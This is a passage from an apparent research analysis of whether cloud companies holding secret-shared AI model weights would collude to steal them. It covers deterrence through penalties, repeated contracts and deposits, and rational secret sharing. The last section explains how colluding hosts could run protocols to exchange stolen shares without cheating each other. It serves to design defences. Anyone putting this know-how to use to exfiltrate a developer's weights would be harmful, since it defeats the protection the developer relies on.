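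This could mean that customers leave slowly and investors underestimate the damage at first, or it could be noise. If a typical share in the index moves by 2.5% a day for company-specific reasons, its return over 251 days varies by about 40%, and the average of 176 such returns varies by about 3%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the price data stop at the end of 2024 and companies that disclosed an incident that year don't have 251 days of prices after it. The 4.9% is also the highest point of the curve, and the gap had narrowed to 4.0% by day 299. ISS compared the companies with the index average and did not estimate what each share would have returned without the incident. It also sells cyber-risk scores, so it has a reason to emphasise large losses.

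Results also depend on what the attackers took. An average loss that mixes stolen card numbers with defaced websites will be lower than one for stolen card numbers alone. None of these studies separately measures losses from the theft of a client's trade secrets, which is the offense a colluding host would commit.

Maréchal and colleagues doubt an effect that others report with confidence, and the difference comes from statistical method. If hackers attack two banks in the same week and bad news then hits all banks, both banks' shares fall. A researcher who treats them as independent cases counts the same bad news twice and underestimates the uncertainty. Maréchal and colleagues corrected for this, and for the tendency of share prices to swing more widely when an attack is announced. The average loss stayed about the same but was no longer statistically significant.

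Publication bias can also inflate the averages. Small studies produce erratic results, and if journals prefer those showing large losses, the published average overstates the loss. *Financial Crime and Punishment* (de Batz and Kočenda, 2023) measured this bias in studies of how share prices fall after news of financial crimes by listed companies. Across 480 estimates from 111 studies, the average loss over the event window was 4.8%, which dropped to 2.1% after correction for the bias. If breach studies have the same problem, their early figure of 2.1% is probably too high, and the newer ones of around 1% may be too.

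### Cases at cloud and identity companies

In July 2023, Microsoft disclosed that Storm-0558, a hacking group it linked to China, had used a stolen signing key to read email at about 25 organisations, including US government departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, later concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Yet Microsoft's shares rose 1.4% the day after the disclosure, when the S&P 500 rose 0.7%. Revenue at Azure, its cloud business, grew 26% in the quarter before the disclosure and 29% in the quarter after it, and no publicly known fine followed.

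In 2019, a former Amazon employee copied records on about 106 million people that Capital One, an American bank, kept on Amazon's cloud. The intruder got in through a firewall the bank had misconfigured. Capital One's shares fell 5.9% the day after it announced the breach, and it later paid an $80 million fine and a $190 million settlement. Amazon's shares fell only 0.7%, on a day when the market lost 0.3%. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 35% in the following quarter. Capital One stayed with Amazon and closed the last of its own data centres the next year.

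Okta, which manages logins for other companies, fared worse. In October 2023, it announced that an intruder had entered its customer-support system, and its shares fell about 12% that day. Revenue growth slowed from 22% to 15% over the next fiscal year, but growth had been slowing before the breach, so we can't tell from these figures how many customers left because of it.

In 2024, hackers used passwords stolen from customers of Snowflake, a data-storage company, to break into their accounts. About 165 organisations may have lost data, and AT&T and Ticketmaster were among the victims. The news emerged in stages from late May to July, soon after Snowflake had lowered its profit forecast, so no event window isolates its effect on the share price. Snowflake's product revenue still grew 30% in the quarter to July and 29% in the next. People whose data was stolen sued both Snowflake and its customers.

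A 2025 breach at F5, which sells equipment and software that direct network traffic, resembles weight theft more closely because the intruders took source code. F5's shares fell more than 10% the day after it disclosed the theft in October. It then forecast revenue growth of 0% to 4% for the coming year, down from 10% in the year just ended, and said the breach would disrupt sales in the short term. However, the code was F5's own, so the theft gave customers reason to doubt its security but not its honesty.

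Okta and F5 each lost about a tenth of their market value within a day, while the share prices of Microsoft and Amazon hardly moved. The two smaller companies sell little besides security and network products, so a breach threatens most of their business. Microsoft and Amazon have many other sources of income, and their cloud customers have built systems around their services and would find it expensive to move. Five cases are too few to show how much each difference matters, but they suggest that a percentage loss taken from specialist companies would overstate the loss at a large cloud provider.

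### Carelessness compared with theft

In all five cases, outsiders did the stealing, and the company was at worst careless. A colluding host would have deliberately stolen from its own client. Customers may forgive a company for being broken into, because the same could happen to its rivals, but they have less reason to trust a company that stole from a client, whatever it says about how it handles their data. Cases of deliberate corporate misconduct should therefore be a closer match for collusion.

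The largest losses come from accounting fraud. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. These companies lost 38% of their market value on average when the news came out. About a quarter of this loss brought the share price down to where honest accounts would have put it. Expected legal penalties made up 8.8% of the loss, or about 3% of the company's value. Karpoff and colleagues attribute the remaining two-thirds, about 25% of the company's value, to lost reputation, meaning the income a company loses when customers buy less and suppliers and lenders demand better terms.

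For environmental violations, by contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' share prices fell by about as much as their legal penalties, so almost none of the loss was reputational. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, they studied 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. In the cases with known penalties, fines and clean-up costs averaged 2.26% of the polluter's market value, while its shares lost 0.62%. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis, also tested newer data, and again found no significant reputational loss.

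The contrast probably arises because a company that falsifies its accounts deceives the investors and lenders it depends on for money, whereas a factory that poisons a river harms its neighbours while its customers still receive the goods they paid for. In the fraud cases, the reputational loss was larger at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, which are promises that the other side can't easily enforce. Cloud hosting involves many such promises, because customers can't see what the host does with their data.

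A host that stole weights would harm a customer, which makes the theft more like the frauds. Its other customers might still feel safe. A supermarket that stores its payroll in the cloud could reason that the host took the weights because they were worth billions, and that nobody would take that risk for a payroll. Drug companies, chip designers and other AI developers, who are some of a cloud company's most valuable customers but a minority of them, would have more to fear.

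How many customers a host would lose also depends on where else they could go. Customers of a company that committed fraud alone can switch to an honest rival. If the three largest cloud companies had pooled their shares, a customer leaving one would find the other two just as guilty, and smaller hosts might not have enough machines to take everyone. Collusion therefore weakens the punishment customers can inflict, and the fraud studies don't capture this because they mostly concern companies acting alone.

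Company size is another difference. The 46 largest companies in the fraud study, which were in the top tenth of the stock market by size, were worth $16.3 billion on average, and many of the others were tiny. A small company may collapse when lenders stop lending to it, while a cloud company with large cash reserves can wait for the scandal to pass.

### A range for L

The estimated loss depends heavily on whether losses grow in proportion to a company's size. The average company in Kamiya and colleagues' sample was worth $59 billion and lost $495 million, or 0.84% of its value. Microsoft, if valued at $3.8 trillion, is about 64 times as large. It would lose $32 billion if it lost the same percentage, but only 0.013% of its value if it lost the same number of dollars. In the running example, deterring theft requires an L of $3.33 billion, so Microsoft would abstain under the first assumption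 and steal under the second.

It makes sense to estimate L from its parts and use the studies as a check, because neither assumption fits the whole loss. A fine depends on the harm done and should be roughly the same for a large company as for a small one. Lost sales should grow with the number of customers who hear the news and can leave.

The low estimate includes only the loss of the developer's business and the maximum legal penalties. A ten-year contract that brings in $2 billion of profit a year is worth $11.7 billion today at a discount factor of 0.9. The criminal fine and civil damages can together reach 6V, or $6 billion when V is $1 billion. The total of $17.7 billion is close to 0.5% of the value of a $3.8 trillion company. The actual loss could be smaller, because the developer might keep the contract and a court might award much less.

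For the middle estimate, suppose the cloud business makes up 40% of the company's value and the company permanently loses 5% of that business. It would then lose 2% of its value, about the same as the corrected average for financial crimes that de Batz and Kočenda report.

The high estimate treats the theft like accounting fraud. In the fraud study, legal and reputational losses totaled about 29% of a company's value. If customers punish only the cloud business, the loss to the whole company is 40% of that, or about 11%. Published averages tend to be too high, and the companies in the study were smaller than the host, so 10% is a generous upper figure.

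The one-shot condition, V ≤ pL, then gives the lowest discovery probability at which a host worth $3.8 trillion abstains.

| Loss as a share of market value | L | Lowest p if V is $1 billion | Lowest p if V is $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $19 billion | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| 2% | $76 billion | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| 10% | $380 billion | 0.26% | 0.79% |

At the example's p of 0.3, even the low estimate of the loss is far more than enough to deter the host. But 0.3 is an invented figure, and the evidence on how often corporate crime comes to light is poor. Karpoff and colleagues noted that the number of enforcement actions for accounting fraud was 40% of the number of companies that corrected their accounts. If every correction followed a fraud, the chance of being caught would be 40%. De Batz and Kočenda cite a much lower estimate from Alawadhi and colleagues, who found that American authorities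 catch and punish only 3.5% of financial misstatements. At 3.5%, a host with a V of $1 billion abstains under the middle estimate but steals under the low one. If it can get the only copy, worth $3 billion, it steals under both. Secret internal use of stolen weights could be even harder to detect than false accounts, because auditors examine accounts every year.

Legal penalties matter more for a smaller host. A company worth $50 billion that only rents out machines would lose $2.5 billion if 5% of its business left, which is less than half of the $6 billion maximum legal penalty. Without any penalty, the company's total loss L, including the example's $1.8 billion hosting contract, would be $4.3 billion, and p would have to be at least 23% to deter it. With the maximum penalty, L rises to $10.3 billion and the required p falls to just under 10%.

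## When future hosting business outweighs a single theft

In the running example, a host's contract is worth $1.8 billion, assuming the host would otherwise earn $0.2 billion a year forever. Economists study such relationships as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to what happened before. A developer that hires a host every year can respond to a theft by never hiring it again.

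Let π be the host's yearly profit from hosting, and let L now stand for every loss from discovery except the hosting contract. An honest host earns π this year and, from next year on, a stream worth πδ + πδ² + πδ³ + … = πδ/(1 − δ) today. A host that pools its share gains V, but with probability p somebody discovers the theft, and the host loses both L and the stream. It therefore abstains if

V ≤ p × (L + πδ/(1 − δ)).

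With V = $1 billion and p = 0.3, the two losses must total at least $3.33 billion. The contract supplies $1.8 billion of this, so the required L falls from $3.33 billion to about $1.53 billion. If the host's situation stays the same and stealing doesn't pay this year, planning to steal next year or every year won't pay either.

The result depends heavily on the host's patience.

| Discount factor δ | Value today of future hosting profit | L still needed |
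|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $0.8 billion | $2.53 billion |
| 0.9 | $1.8 billion | $1.53 billion |
| 0.95 | $3.8 billion | none |

The contract alone deters the host if δ is above about 0.943. A host that is short of cash may have a much lower δ because it values next year's money less.

The general result behind this calculation is the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version for players who discount the future. If the game repeats forever and the players are patient enough, any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it can be an equilibrium. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition that makes it possible to reward the players who carry out a punishment.

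The theorem shows that honest hosting can be an equilibrium, but not that hosts will choose it, because many other outcomes are equilibria too. It also assumes that players see each other's past actions and that the game has no known end, and both assumptions may fail for hosting.

### Contracts that end

In the last year of a contract, the host has no future profit to lose. The table shows how this deterrent shrinks in the running example as the contract nears its end.

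| Years of hosting left after this one | Value today of the remaining profit | L still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.17 billion | $2.16 billion |
| 5 | $0.74 billion | $2.60 billion |
| 2 | $0.34 billion | $2.99 billion |
| 0 | $0 | $3.33 billion |

A known end date can also weaken the hosts' reason to stay honest in earlier years. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) describes this problem for sellers of goods whose quality buyers can't check in advance. If everyone knows a seller's last period, buyers expect it to cheat then and won't pay for high quality. The period before becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the start. A developer that expected theft in the final year would likewise take its shares back a year early, and the hosts would then have the same reason to steal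 in the new final year.

This unravelling starts only if the host would steal in the final year. At p = 0.3, a host with an L above $3.33 billion stays honest even then. The maximum legal penalties estimated earlier, about $6 billion, would exceed that threshold. Unravelling is a more serious problem for small hosts that can't pay such penalties, and for any host when p is low.

Klein and Leffler note that the problem also eases when nobody knows the end date. Suppose the developer renews the contract each year with probability c, whatever the host does. The host then discounts future profit by δc instead of δ. With c = 0.8, δc is 0.72, the future profit is worth only $0.51 billion, and L must be at least $2.82 billion. Developers that often change hosts for ordinary commercial reasons therefore weaken their deterrent.

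Growth in hosting profit makes the stream worth more. If profit rises by 5% a year, the stream is worth $3.44 billion, enough to deter the host without any other penalty. Cloud companies are now growing much faster than that. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's sales rose 103% in the third quarter of 2026. But that figure covers all of Google Cloud's customers, and a host loses the growth from one developer's contract only if that developer would otherwise have stayed.

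Hosts can also copy their shares and pool them after their contracts end, but the model loses value while they wait. If a stolen model's advantage halves every six months, as in the earlier estimate of V, a theft worth $1 billion today would be worth $62.5 million in two years, and a loss of $208 million would be enough to deter it. A developer could therefore stop giving a host new models two years before its contract ends, so that the host's shares lose most of their value while it still has future business to lose.

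### Late discovery and scarce machines

Late discovery weakens the threat because the host keeps its hosting profit in the meantime. A three-year delay raises the total loss needed to $4.57 billion and the required L from $1.53 billion to $2.77 billion. If nobody ever traces the theft, the host keeps both the contract and the model.

Even after discovering a theft, the developer may keep a host that it can't easily replace, and machines are scarce at present. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) says Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (钛媒体, 2026), a Chinese report on the same companies' results, describes customers queuing for computing power and order books that run to 2028.

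*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) studies threats that would hurt both sides. Suppose two players cooperate because each threatens to stop forever if the other cheats. After one cheats, both would still do better by resuming cooperation. If they can talk, they will probably agree to do so, and a player who foresees this has little to fear from cheating. A developer's threat to dismiss a host has this weakness whenever the developer would struggle to replace that host.

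Their solution is a punishment that hurts the cheater and leaves the other player at least as well off as before. A developer could keep the host but pay it only its costs for five years, then return to the normal price. The host would lose $0.74 billion in today's money and the developer would gain the same amount. The host would have a reason to accept because it would earn normal profits again later. After multiplying by p, the deterrent is $0.22 billion, compared with $0.54 billion for dismissal. The developer would also be leaving its shares with a known thief that had only $1.06 billion of future profit left to protect.

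A shortage of machines also reduces what the host loses by being dismissed. If customers are queuing, the host can rent the same machines to somebody else, so π should include only the profit it can't replace. Suppose a new customer would bring in $0.15 billion a year. Dismissal then costs the host $0.05 billion a year, the stream of lost profit is worth $0.45 billion, and the required L is $2.88 billion. Future business therefore deters theft best when machines are plentiful and customers are hard to find, because the developer is then more willing to dismiss a host and the host loses more if dismissed.

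### Punishing on uncertain evidence

A developer will rarely see hosts pooling their shares. It will more likely see a rival's model that behaves suspiciously like its own, or an unexplained fall in sales, and either could have an innocent cause. Economists call this imperfect monitoring.

The classic analysis, Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), is about a cartel of companies that have agreed to restrict output to keep prices high. Each company sees the market price but not what the others produce, so it can't tell whether a low price means that somebody has cheated or that demand is weak. The companies agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all go back to competing for a fixed period, then resume the cartel.

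A company that produces a little more than its quota earns more now but raises the risk of a price war. The cartel sets its quotas and trigger so that these two effects balance, and in equilibrium nobody cheats. Price wars still break out because demand is sometimes weak, and the companies fight them even though they all know nobody cheated. If they ignored innocent-looking price falls, cheating would become safe. In one illustration, with figures close to estimates for American railways in the 1880s, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

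A developer that punishes hosts on uncertain evidence will also punish honest ones. Suppose it cancels a contract whenever a suspicious model appears, which happens in 5% of years when the host is honest and 35% of years when the host steals. A theft then raises the risk of cancellation by 30 percentage points, matching the example's p. But an honest host now has a 5% chance each year of losing its contract, which lowers the value of its future profit from $1.8 billion to $1.24 billion. The contract's deterrent effect falls by almost a third, from $0.54 billion to $0.37 billion.

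Splitting the weights makes it easier to work out who is responsible. In Green and Porter's cartel, nobody can tell which company cheated, so all of them suffer. If rebuilding a model takes all three shares and a copy turns up, either all three hosts took part or the copy came from somewhere else, such as an intruder or the developer's own staff. If any two shares are enough, one host may be innocent, and punishing all three gives each host less reason to be honest.

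### Paying hosts more than their costs

A developer can strengthen the deterrent by paying hosts more. Klein and Leffler show that when buyers can't check quality in advance, a seller in a perfectly competitive market always cheats, because the price just covers its costs and it has no future profit to lose. A higher price gives the seller future profit that it would lose by cheating. They compare the extra amount to "protection money" that buyers pay for honest performance.

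Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived the size of this premium. If a good product costs c to make, a bad one costs c₀ and the interest rate is r, the price of a good product must be

c + r(c − c₀).

A seller that cheats saves c − c₀ once, and the premium is the interest on that saving. Slow or unreliable detection raises the premium, just as a higher interest rate would. If buyers learn the truth with probability 0.5, the premium doubles. In both this version and the published one, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), the premium also repays the seller for building its reputation.

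The condition for hosting has the same form. Since δ = 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of 11.1%, it becomes

π ≥ 0.111 × (V/p − L).

If L is zero, the host must earn at least $370 million a year, which is $170 million more than in the running example. Paying this to all three hosts would cost the developer an extra $511 million a year, or $4.6 billion in present value. That could be reasonable if a theft would cost the developer more than $4.6 billion. If p is 0.03, however, each host must earn $3.7 billion a year, and almost any other protection would be cheaper.

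In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers refuse any offer below the price that guarantees quality, because they know the seller would cheat. A developer that takes the lowest bid loses this protection. Klein and Leffler also show that sellers can offer collateral by investing in assets that become worthless if their customers leave. Ordinary AI processors are poor collateral while other customers are waiting to use them. A private network between the hosts, useful only for running secret-shared models, would be better.

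### When one leak keeps paying

The gain from a theft, V, is also a stream of future profits. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) calculates the penalty needed to deter collusion when a single act keeps paying.

Their main case is a blockchain whose users encrypt their transactions so that nobody can trade ahead of them. The members of a committee each hold a share of the decryption key, and they decrypt a batch of transactions only after its order is fixed. Any k of the n members could decrypt early and sell the information to a trader. If the committee uses the same key for many batches, one sale exposes all of them.

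Lin and colleagues divide time into rounds. A coalition S can earn v_r(S) from early access to the data of round r. If it leaks in round t, the buyer gets access to a set of rounds R_S(t), which always includes t itself. The reachable value of the leak is

Λ_t(S) = the sum of δ^(r−t) × v_r(S) over all rounds r in R_S(t).

The coalition's exposure, κ(S), is the penalty it bears for leaking, such as a deposit that the blockchain confiscates. The main theorem is that the coalition is deterred if and only if

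κ(S) ≥ Λ_t(S) for every round t.

The proof assumes that each coalition leaks only once, because a leak is public and ends the members' role as hosts. The value of a coalition's plan therefore depends only on when it leaks, and a leak in round t is worth Λ_t(S) − κ(S) at that time. The coalition can gain if and only if this value is positive in some round, in which case it can behave honestly until that round and then leak. With a single round, the theorem reduces to the one-shot condition.

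The penalty needed depends mainly on how many rounds one leak can reach. Suppose there are T rounds, each worth 1, and no discounting. If a leaked key works in every later round, the exposure must be at least T. A designer who considers only one round's profit then underestimates the penalty by a factor of T, and no fixed penalty is enough if T can grow without limit. If the key works only in its own round, which Lin and colleagues call context binding, an exposure of 1 is enough. With a discount factor δ, if a leak reaches at most ρ rounds worth at most v each, an exposure of v(1 − δ^ρ)/(1 − δ) is always enough, which never exceeds ρv.

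Their worksheet applies this to a committee whose key protects $50,000 of value per epoch (a fixed period on the blockchain), with a δ of 0.95 per epoch.

| What one leak reaches | Exposure needed |
|---|---|
| Every later epoch | $1,000,000 |
| Four epochs | $185,494 |
| One epoch | $50,000 |

If the chance of discovery is 40%, a $500,000 fine amounts to an expected penalty of $200,000, which is enough for the second and third designs but only a fifth of what the first requires.

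They also use data on 196,691 attacks in which traders exploited other people's transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. The median attack earned $24.07, and the largest earned $20,084.01. A key used for 32 blocks needs an exposure of $770.24 at the median profit and $642,688.32 at the largest.

The exposure also has to be divided among the members. Suppose every host puts down the same deposit and a coalition's reachable value, λ_m, depends only on its size m. The smallest deposit that deters every coalition is the largest value of λ_m/m for m from k to n. If stolen weights are worth $3 billion in total to any successful coalition, each of three hosts must deposit $1.5 billion when two shares are enough to rebuild the model, but only $1 billion when all three are needed. Larger coalitions can set the requirement if they gain more per member. If two hosts could gain $2 billion and three could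 gain $3.6 billion, each host would have to deposit $1.2 billion.

With unequal deposits, finding the cheapest arrangement is a linear program, a problem of minimising a sum subject to linear constraints:

minimise d₁ + d₂ + … + d_n, with the deposits in each coalition adding up to at least its reachable value.

This is called a covering program because the deposits have to cover every coalition's gain. Suppose any two of hosts A, B and C can rebuild a model. Only A builds AI models, so a coalition that includes A gains $3 billion, while B and C together gain $1 billion. The cheapest solution is a deposit of $2.5 billion from A and $0.5 billion from each of the others, for a total of $3.5 billion. Equal deposits would have to be $1.5 billion each, for a total of $4.5 billion.

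If investigators can identify only the hosts whose shares were used, a larger coalition could rebuild the model with the minimum number of shares and divide the gains afterwards. Lin and colleagues point out that what the identifiable hosts stand to lose would then have to deter the whole coalition.

### How long stolen weights keep paying

A blockchain committee can limit the damage from a leak by changing its key, and hosts can similarly refresh their shares by adding random numbers that cancel out. If the hosts in the earlier example add 10, 20 and 70 to their shares of 62, 81 and 64 and keep only the last two digits, they get 72, 1 and 34. The last two digits of the sum are still 07. An intruder who copied one share before the change and the other two after it can't combine them. But refreshing the shares doesn't disable a copy of the model that someone has already rebuilt, since that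 copy works without them.

The leak therefore pays until the model is obsolete. If a stolen model earns its holders $1.1 billion a year in total for three years, starting at once, its reachable value is

1.1 + 1.1 × 0.9 + 1.1 × 0.81 ≈ $2.98 billion,

close to the $3 billion that the three hosts gain together in the running example. Its useful life makes a large difference to the result.

| Useful life of the stolen model | Reachable value |
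|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.1 billion |
| 3 years | $2.98 billion |
| 5 years | $4.50 billion |
| Forever | $11 billion |

Releasing a better model reduces the value of stolen weights, as changing a key does for a stolen key. If the developer or its competitors make the stolen model obsolete after one year instead of three, the exposure needed to deter theft falls by almost two-thirds. A developer can't schedule this the way a committee schedules new keys, because it depends on research and on competitors. A thief that distils the stolen model into its own next model may also keep benefiting after the stolen one is obsolete.

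Penalties that grow with use would deter a leak even when no one knows how long it will stay profitable. Lin and colleagues show that it is enough for the charge to at least equal the gain in each round. Damages based on a thief's profits work roughly like this if the court multiplies them by at least 1/p.

Continued use may also produce new evidence. Suppose investigators have a 10% chance of tracing the theft in each of the three years that the hosts use the model. Under Lin and colleagues' formula for this case, the expected penalty is 24.7% of the fine in today's money. The hosts' combined fine would have to be at least $12.1 billion to outweigh the $2.98 billion.

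The biggest difference between a committee's key and secretly pooled weights is that a leak of the key is assumed to be public and to end the coalition's role. Hosts that pool weights in secret keep their contracts and receive shares of the developer's next model, which they can pool again. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a coalition that could keep leaking after a single penalty would collect the value of every later round, and that changing keys would not help.

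In the example, hosts that always had the developer's latest model would earn $1.1 billion a year for as long as the arrangement lasted, which would be worth $11 billion if it never ended. Obsolescence limits the value of a single theft, but a lasting agreement to steal avoids that limit because the hosts replace each obsolete model with a new one.

### When hosts also deal with each other repeatedly

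Repeated dealings can make collusion more stable for the same reason that they can make hosts honest. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) applies this reasoning to strangers who agree to ask for each other's papers in academic peer review and write inflated reviews. Each one gains g per round on average from the partner's help and bears a cost w for helping in return, including the risk of punishment. If one betrays the other, both go back to honest behaviour forever. A betrayer saves w once but loses every later round of collusion, so the arrangement holds if

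(g − w)/(1 − δ) ≥ g, or δ ≥ w/g.

Hosts that steal each new model would be in a similar position. Suppose they share the $1.1 billion a year equally, so each receives $0.37 billion. One of them could trick the other two and keep the only copy of the current model. It would earn the full $2.98 billion over the next three years, but the others would never pool shares with it again, and they can't rebuild later models without its share. Leaving aside penalties, continued collusion is worth $3.67 billion to each host at δ = 0.9, so none cheats. Collusion is stable whenever δ is above about 0.87.

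Patience can therefore support either honest hosting or collusion. A patient host has more reason to protect its contract, but it also makes a more reliable partner in a long conspiracy. Similarly, a longer contract raises the value of honest hosting but gives the hosts more time to learn to trust each other. A developer could change hosts with each new model to break up such relationships, but this would remove the prospect of future business that keeps hosts honest. The developer may also have few other hosts to choose from, since few companies operate at this scale. Amazon's cloud business alone had $46 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Haranas, out of a worldwide market of $168 billion.

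If the hosts expect to steal only one model, a host that cheats the others doesn't lose the chance to join them in later thefts. Each host would then prefer a sole copy worth $3 billion to one of three copies worth $1 billion each, and would hesitate to hand over its share first.

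## Rational secret sharing and the colluders' own problem of trust

After three hosts agree to pool their shares, each must still send its own share to the other two. A host that receives both of the others' shares without sending its own ends up with the only stolen copy. Cryptographers have studied this problem since 2004 as rational secret sharing, although their aim was to help the parties recover the secret.

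### Why nobody sends a share

In *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, Halpern and Teague (2004) assume that each party's payoff depends only on who learns the secret, that each party prefers to learn it, and that each prefers fewer others to learn it, whether or not it does so itself.

The running example fits these assumptions. Leaving penalties aside, a sole copy is worth 3 (in billions of dollars), one of three copies is worth 1, and no copy is worth 0. Suppose the hosts send their shares simultaneously, so that each must decide before it sees what the others do. Host A then faces these payoffs:

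| What the other two hosts do | A sends its share | A withholds its share |
|---|---|---|
| Both send | 1 | 3 |
| One sends | 0, and the host that withheld has the only copy | 0, and nobody has a copy |
| Neither sends | 0 | 0 |

Withholding is never worse for A and is sometimes better, so it weakly dominates sending. The other hosts reason the same way, so nobody sends anything.

A lower threshold changes this only slightly. If any two shares are enough to rebuild the model and all three hosts send theirs, no host gains by withholding alone, because the others can still rebuild it. Sending is then a Nash equilibrium, but a fragile one. A host loses nothing by withholding when both others send, and it gains if only one of them sends, because the sender then cannot rebuild the model. Two hosts could also swap shares privately and leave out the third. Desmedt and Slinko (2019), in *Realistic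 versus Rational Secret Sharing*, call this a Nash equilibrium, but under Halpern and Teague's preferences it is one only if neither host can back out of the swap.

Spreading the exchange over several rounds doesn't help if everyone knows when it ends. Nobody sends in the last round, so the exchange unravels back to the first, as cooperation does under a hosting contract with a known end date. Halpern and Teague prove that if a protocol has a known limit on its number of rounds, following it cannot be a Nash equilibrium that survives repeated deletion of all weakly dominated strategies.

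The theorem depends on this definition, and Halpern and Teague note that it doesn't hold for subgame-perfect equilibrium. But Desmedt and Slinko show that the problem returns, even under subgame-perfect equilibrium, when hosts take turns. If the game ends as soon as anyone can rebuild the secret, the host that sends the decisive share learns nothing by sending it. It only lets another host learn the secret, so it does better to stay silent.

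### Hiding the round that counts

The solution is to keep the hosts from knowing which round is the real one. Suppose each of three hosts tosses a coin and sends its share only on heads. A host that withholds its share after heads will usually find that the other two didn't both send theirs, and they will then refuse to continue. This simple version fails if exactly two coins land heads, because the host with tails receives both missing shares and can leave with the only full copy of the weights.

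Halpern and Teague fix the flaw with a protocol that runs as follows.

1. An issuer who knows the secret splits it afresh and gives each host a signed share.
2. Each host secretly picks a bit, which is 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise. It splits the bit into two random bits that add up to it (counting 1 + 1 as 0) and sends one to each neighbour.
3. Each host adds its own bit to the piece it received from one neighbour and passes the sum to the other. Every host can now work out whether the number of 1s is odd or even, but not which of the others picked what.
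4. If the number is odd, each host that picked 1 sends its share to the others.
5. If the number is even and nobody sent a share, or it is odd and exactly one host did, the hosts ask the issuer for new shares and start again. In any other case they stop, because either everyone has the secret or somebody has cheated.

| Number of 1s | Chance if α = 0.4 | Result when everyone is honest |
|---|---|---|
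| 3 | 6.4% | All three send, and all learn the secret |
| 2 | 28.8% | Nobody sends, and the hosts start again |
| 1 | 43.2% | One host sends, nobody learns the secret, and they start again |
| 0 | 21.6% | Nobody sends, and the hosts start again |

A host has a reason to cheat only when it picked 1 and the total is odd. The other two bits are then either both 1 or both 0, and the chance that both are 1 is α²/(α² + (1 − α)²). If they are, withholding gives the host a sole copy worth 3. If they aren't, the others notice the missing share and stop for good, which leaves the host with 0. An honest host eventually gets 1. It therefore sends its share if

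3α² / (α² + (1 − α)²) < 1.

Multiplying out gives α² + 2α − 1 < 0, so α must be below √2 − 1, or about 0.414. At α = 0.4, withholding is worth 0.92 on average, slightly less than the 1 from honesty.

The limit on α falls as a sole copy becomes more valuable. If a sole copy is worth R times as much as a shared one, α must be below 1/(1 + √(R − 1)), which is 0.25 for R = 10. A smaller α makes the protocol longer, because the expected number of rounds is 5/α³, or 78 rounds at α = 0.4 and 320 at α = 0.25. Computers that exchange short messages can manage this many rounds.

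Colluding hosts can't use this protocol as it stands, because the developer would have to act as the issuer and deal new shares of its own model after every failed attempt to steal it.

### Doing without an issuer

Gordon and Katz (2006), in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*, found a simpler protocol that also works for two parties, a case Halpern and Teague had thought impossible. In each round, the dealer hands out shares of the real secret with probability β and shares of a fake one otherwise. The parties can't tell which they have until they combine the shares, and then a fake is obvious. Each party is supposed to send its share in every round, and if anyone withholds, the others stop. A party that withholds gets a payoff of 3 with probability β and 0 otherwise, while honesty eventually gives it 1, so honesty is better if 3β < 1. At β = 0.3, the parties need 3.3 rounds on average.

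They also show how to replace the dealer with a joint computation after the original split. The parties feed in their signed shares, and the computation checks the signatures and returns fresh shares of either the real secret or a fake. Hosts of a secret-shared model already have software for joint computation, and they would recognise a fake model at once because it would produce nonsense. Abraham and colleagues independently published a similar protocol in 2006 that also resists groups of defectors.

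This design has two weak points. The parties must send their messages simultaneously, since otherwise each would wait for the others and nobody would send. The joint computation may also rely on encryption that a patient party could eventually break, for example by trying one key in every round. Kol and Naor (2008) argue in *Games for Exchanging Information* that a protocol with such encryption has a last round, though an extremely distant one, from which backward induction can start.

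Kol and Naor's first solution gives the parties lists of candidate secrets with different random lengths, so that nobody can tell which round is the last. They prove that two parties can't do this with shares of limited length. Hosts would need the developer to prepare such unusual shares. Kol and Naor (2008) present a second protocol in *Cryptography and Game Theory* that works with any shares the parties can authenticate. In each round, the parties encrypt their shares under a new key. Most of these keys are "meaningless", which means that messages encrypted under them contain no information, and the parties learn which kind of key they used only after the exchange. Of these protocols, this one comes closest to what hosts with ordinary shares could use.

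The distant last round is probably not a practical obstacle. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition of equilibrium that disregards gains that depend on events of negligible probability, such as guessing a key. Under that definition, hosts can ignore what would happen after trillions of rounds.

*Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks* (Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache, 2010) removes the need for simultaneous messages. The dealer picks the real round in advance and arranges for the parties to learn that it was real only one round later. By the time a party knows it has the secret, the others have it too. Stopping earlier succeeds with probability β. The protocol resists coalitions of up to t − 1 parties and tolerates messages that arrive late or out of order. The dealer has to prepare the shares specially, but only once,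 and colluding hosts could in principle prepare them through a joint computation instead.

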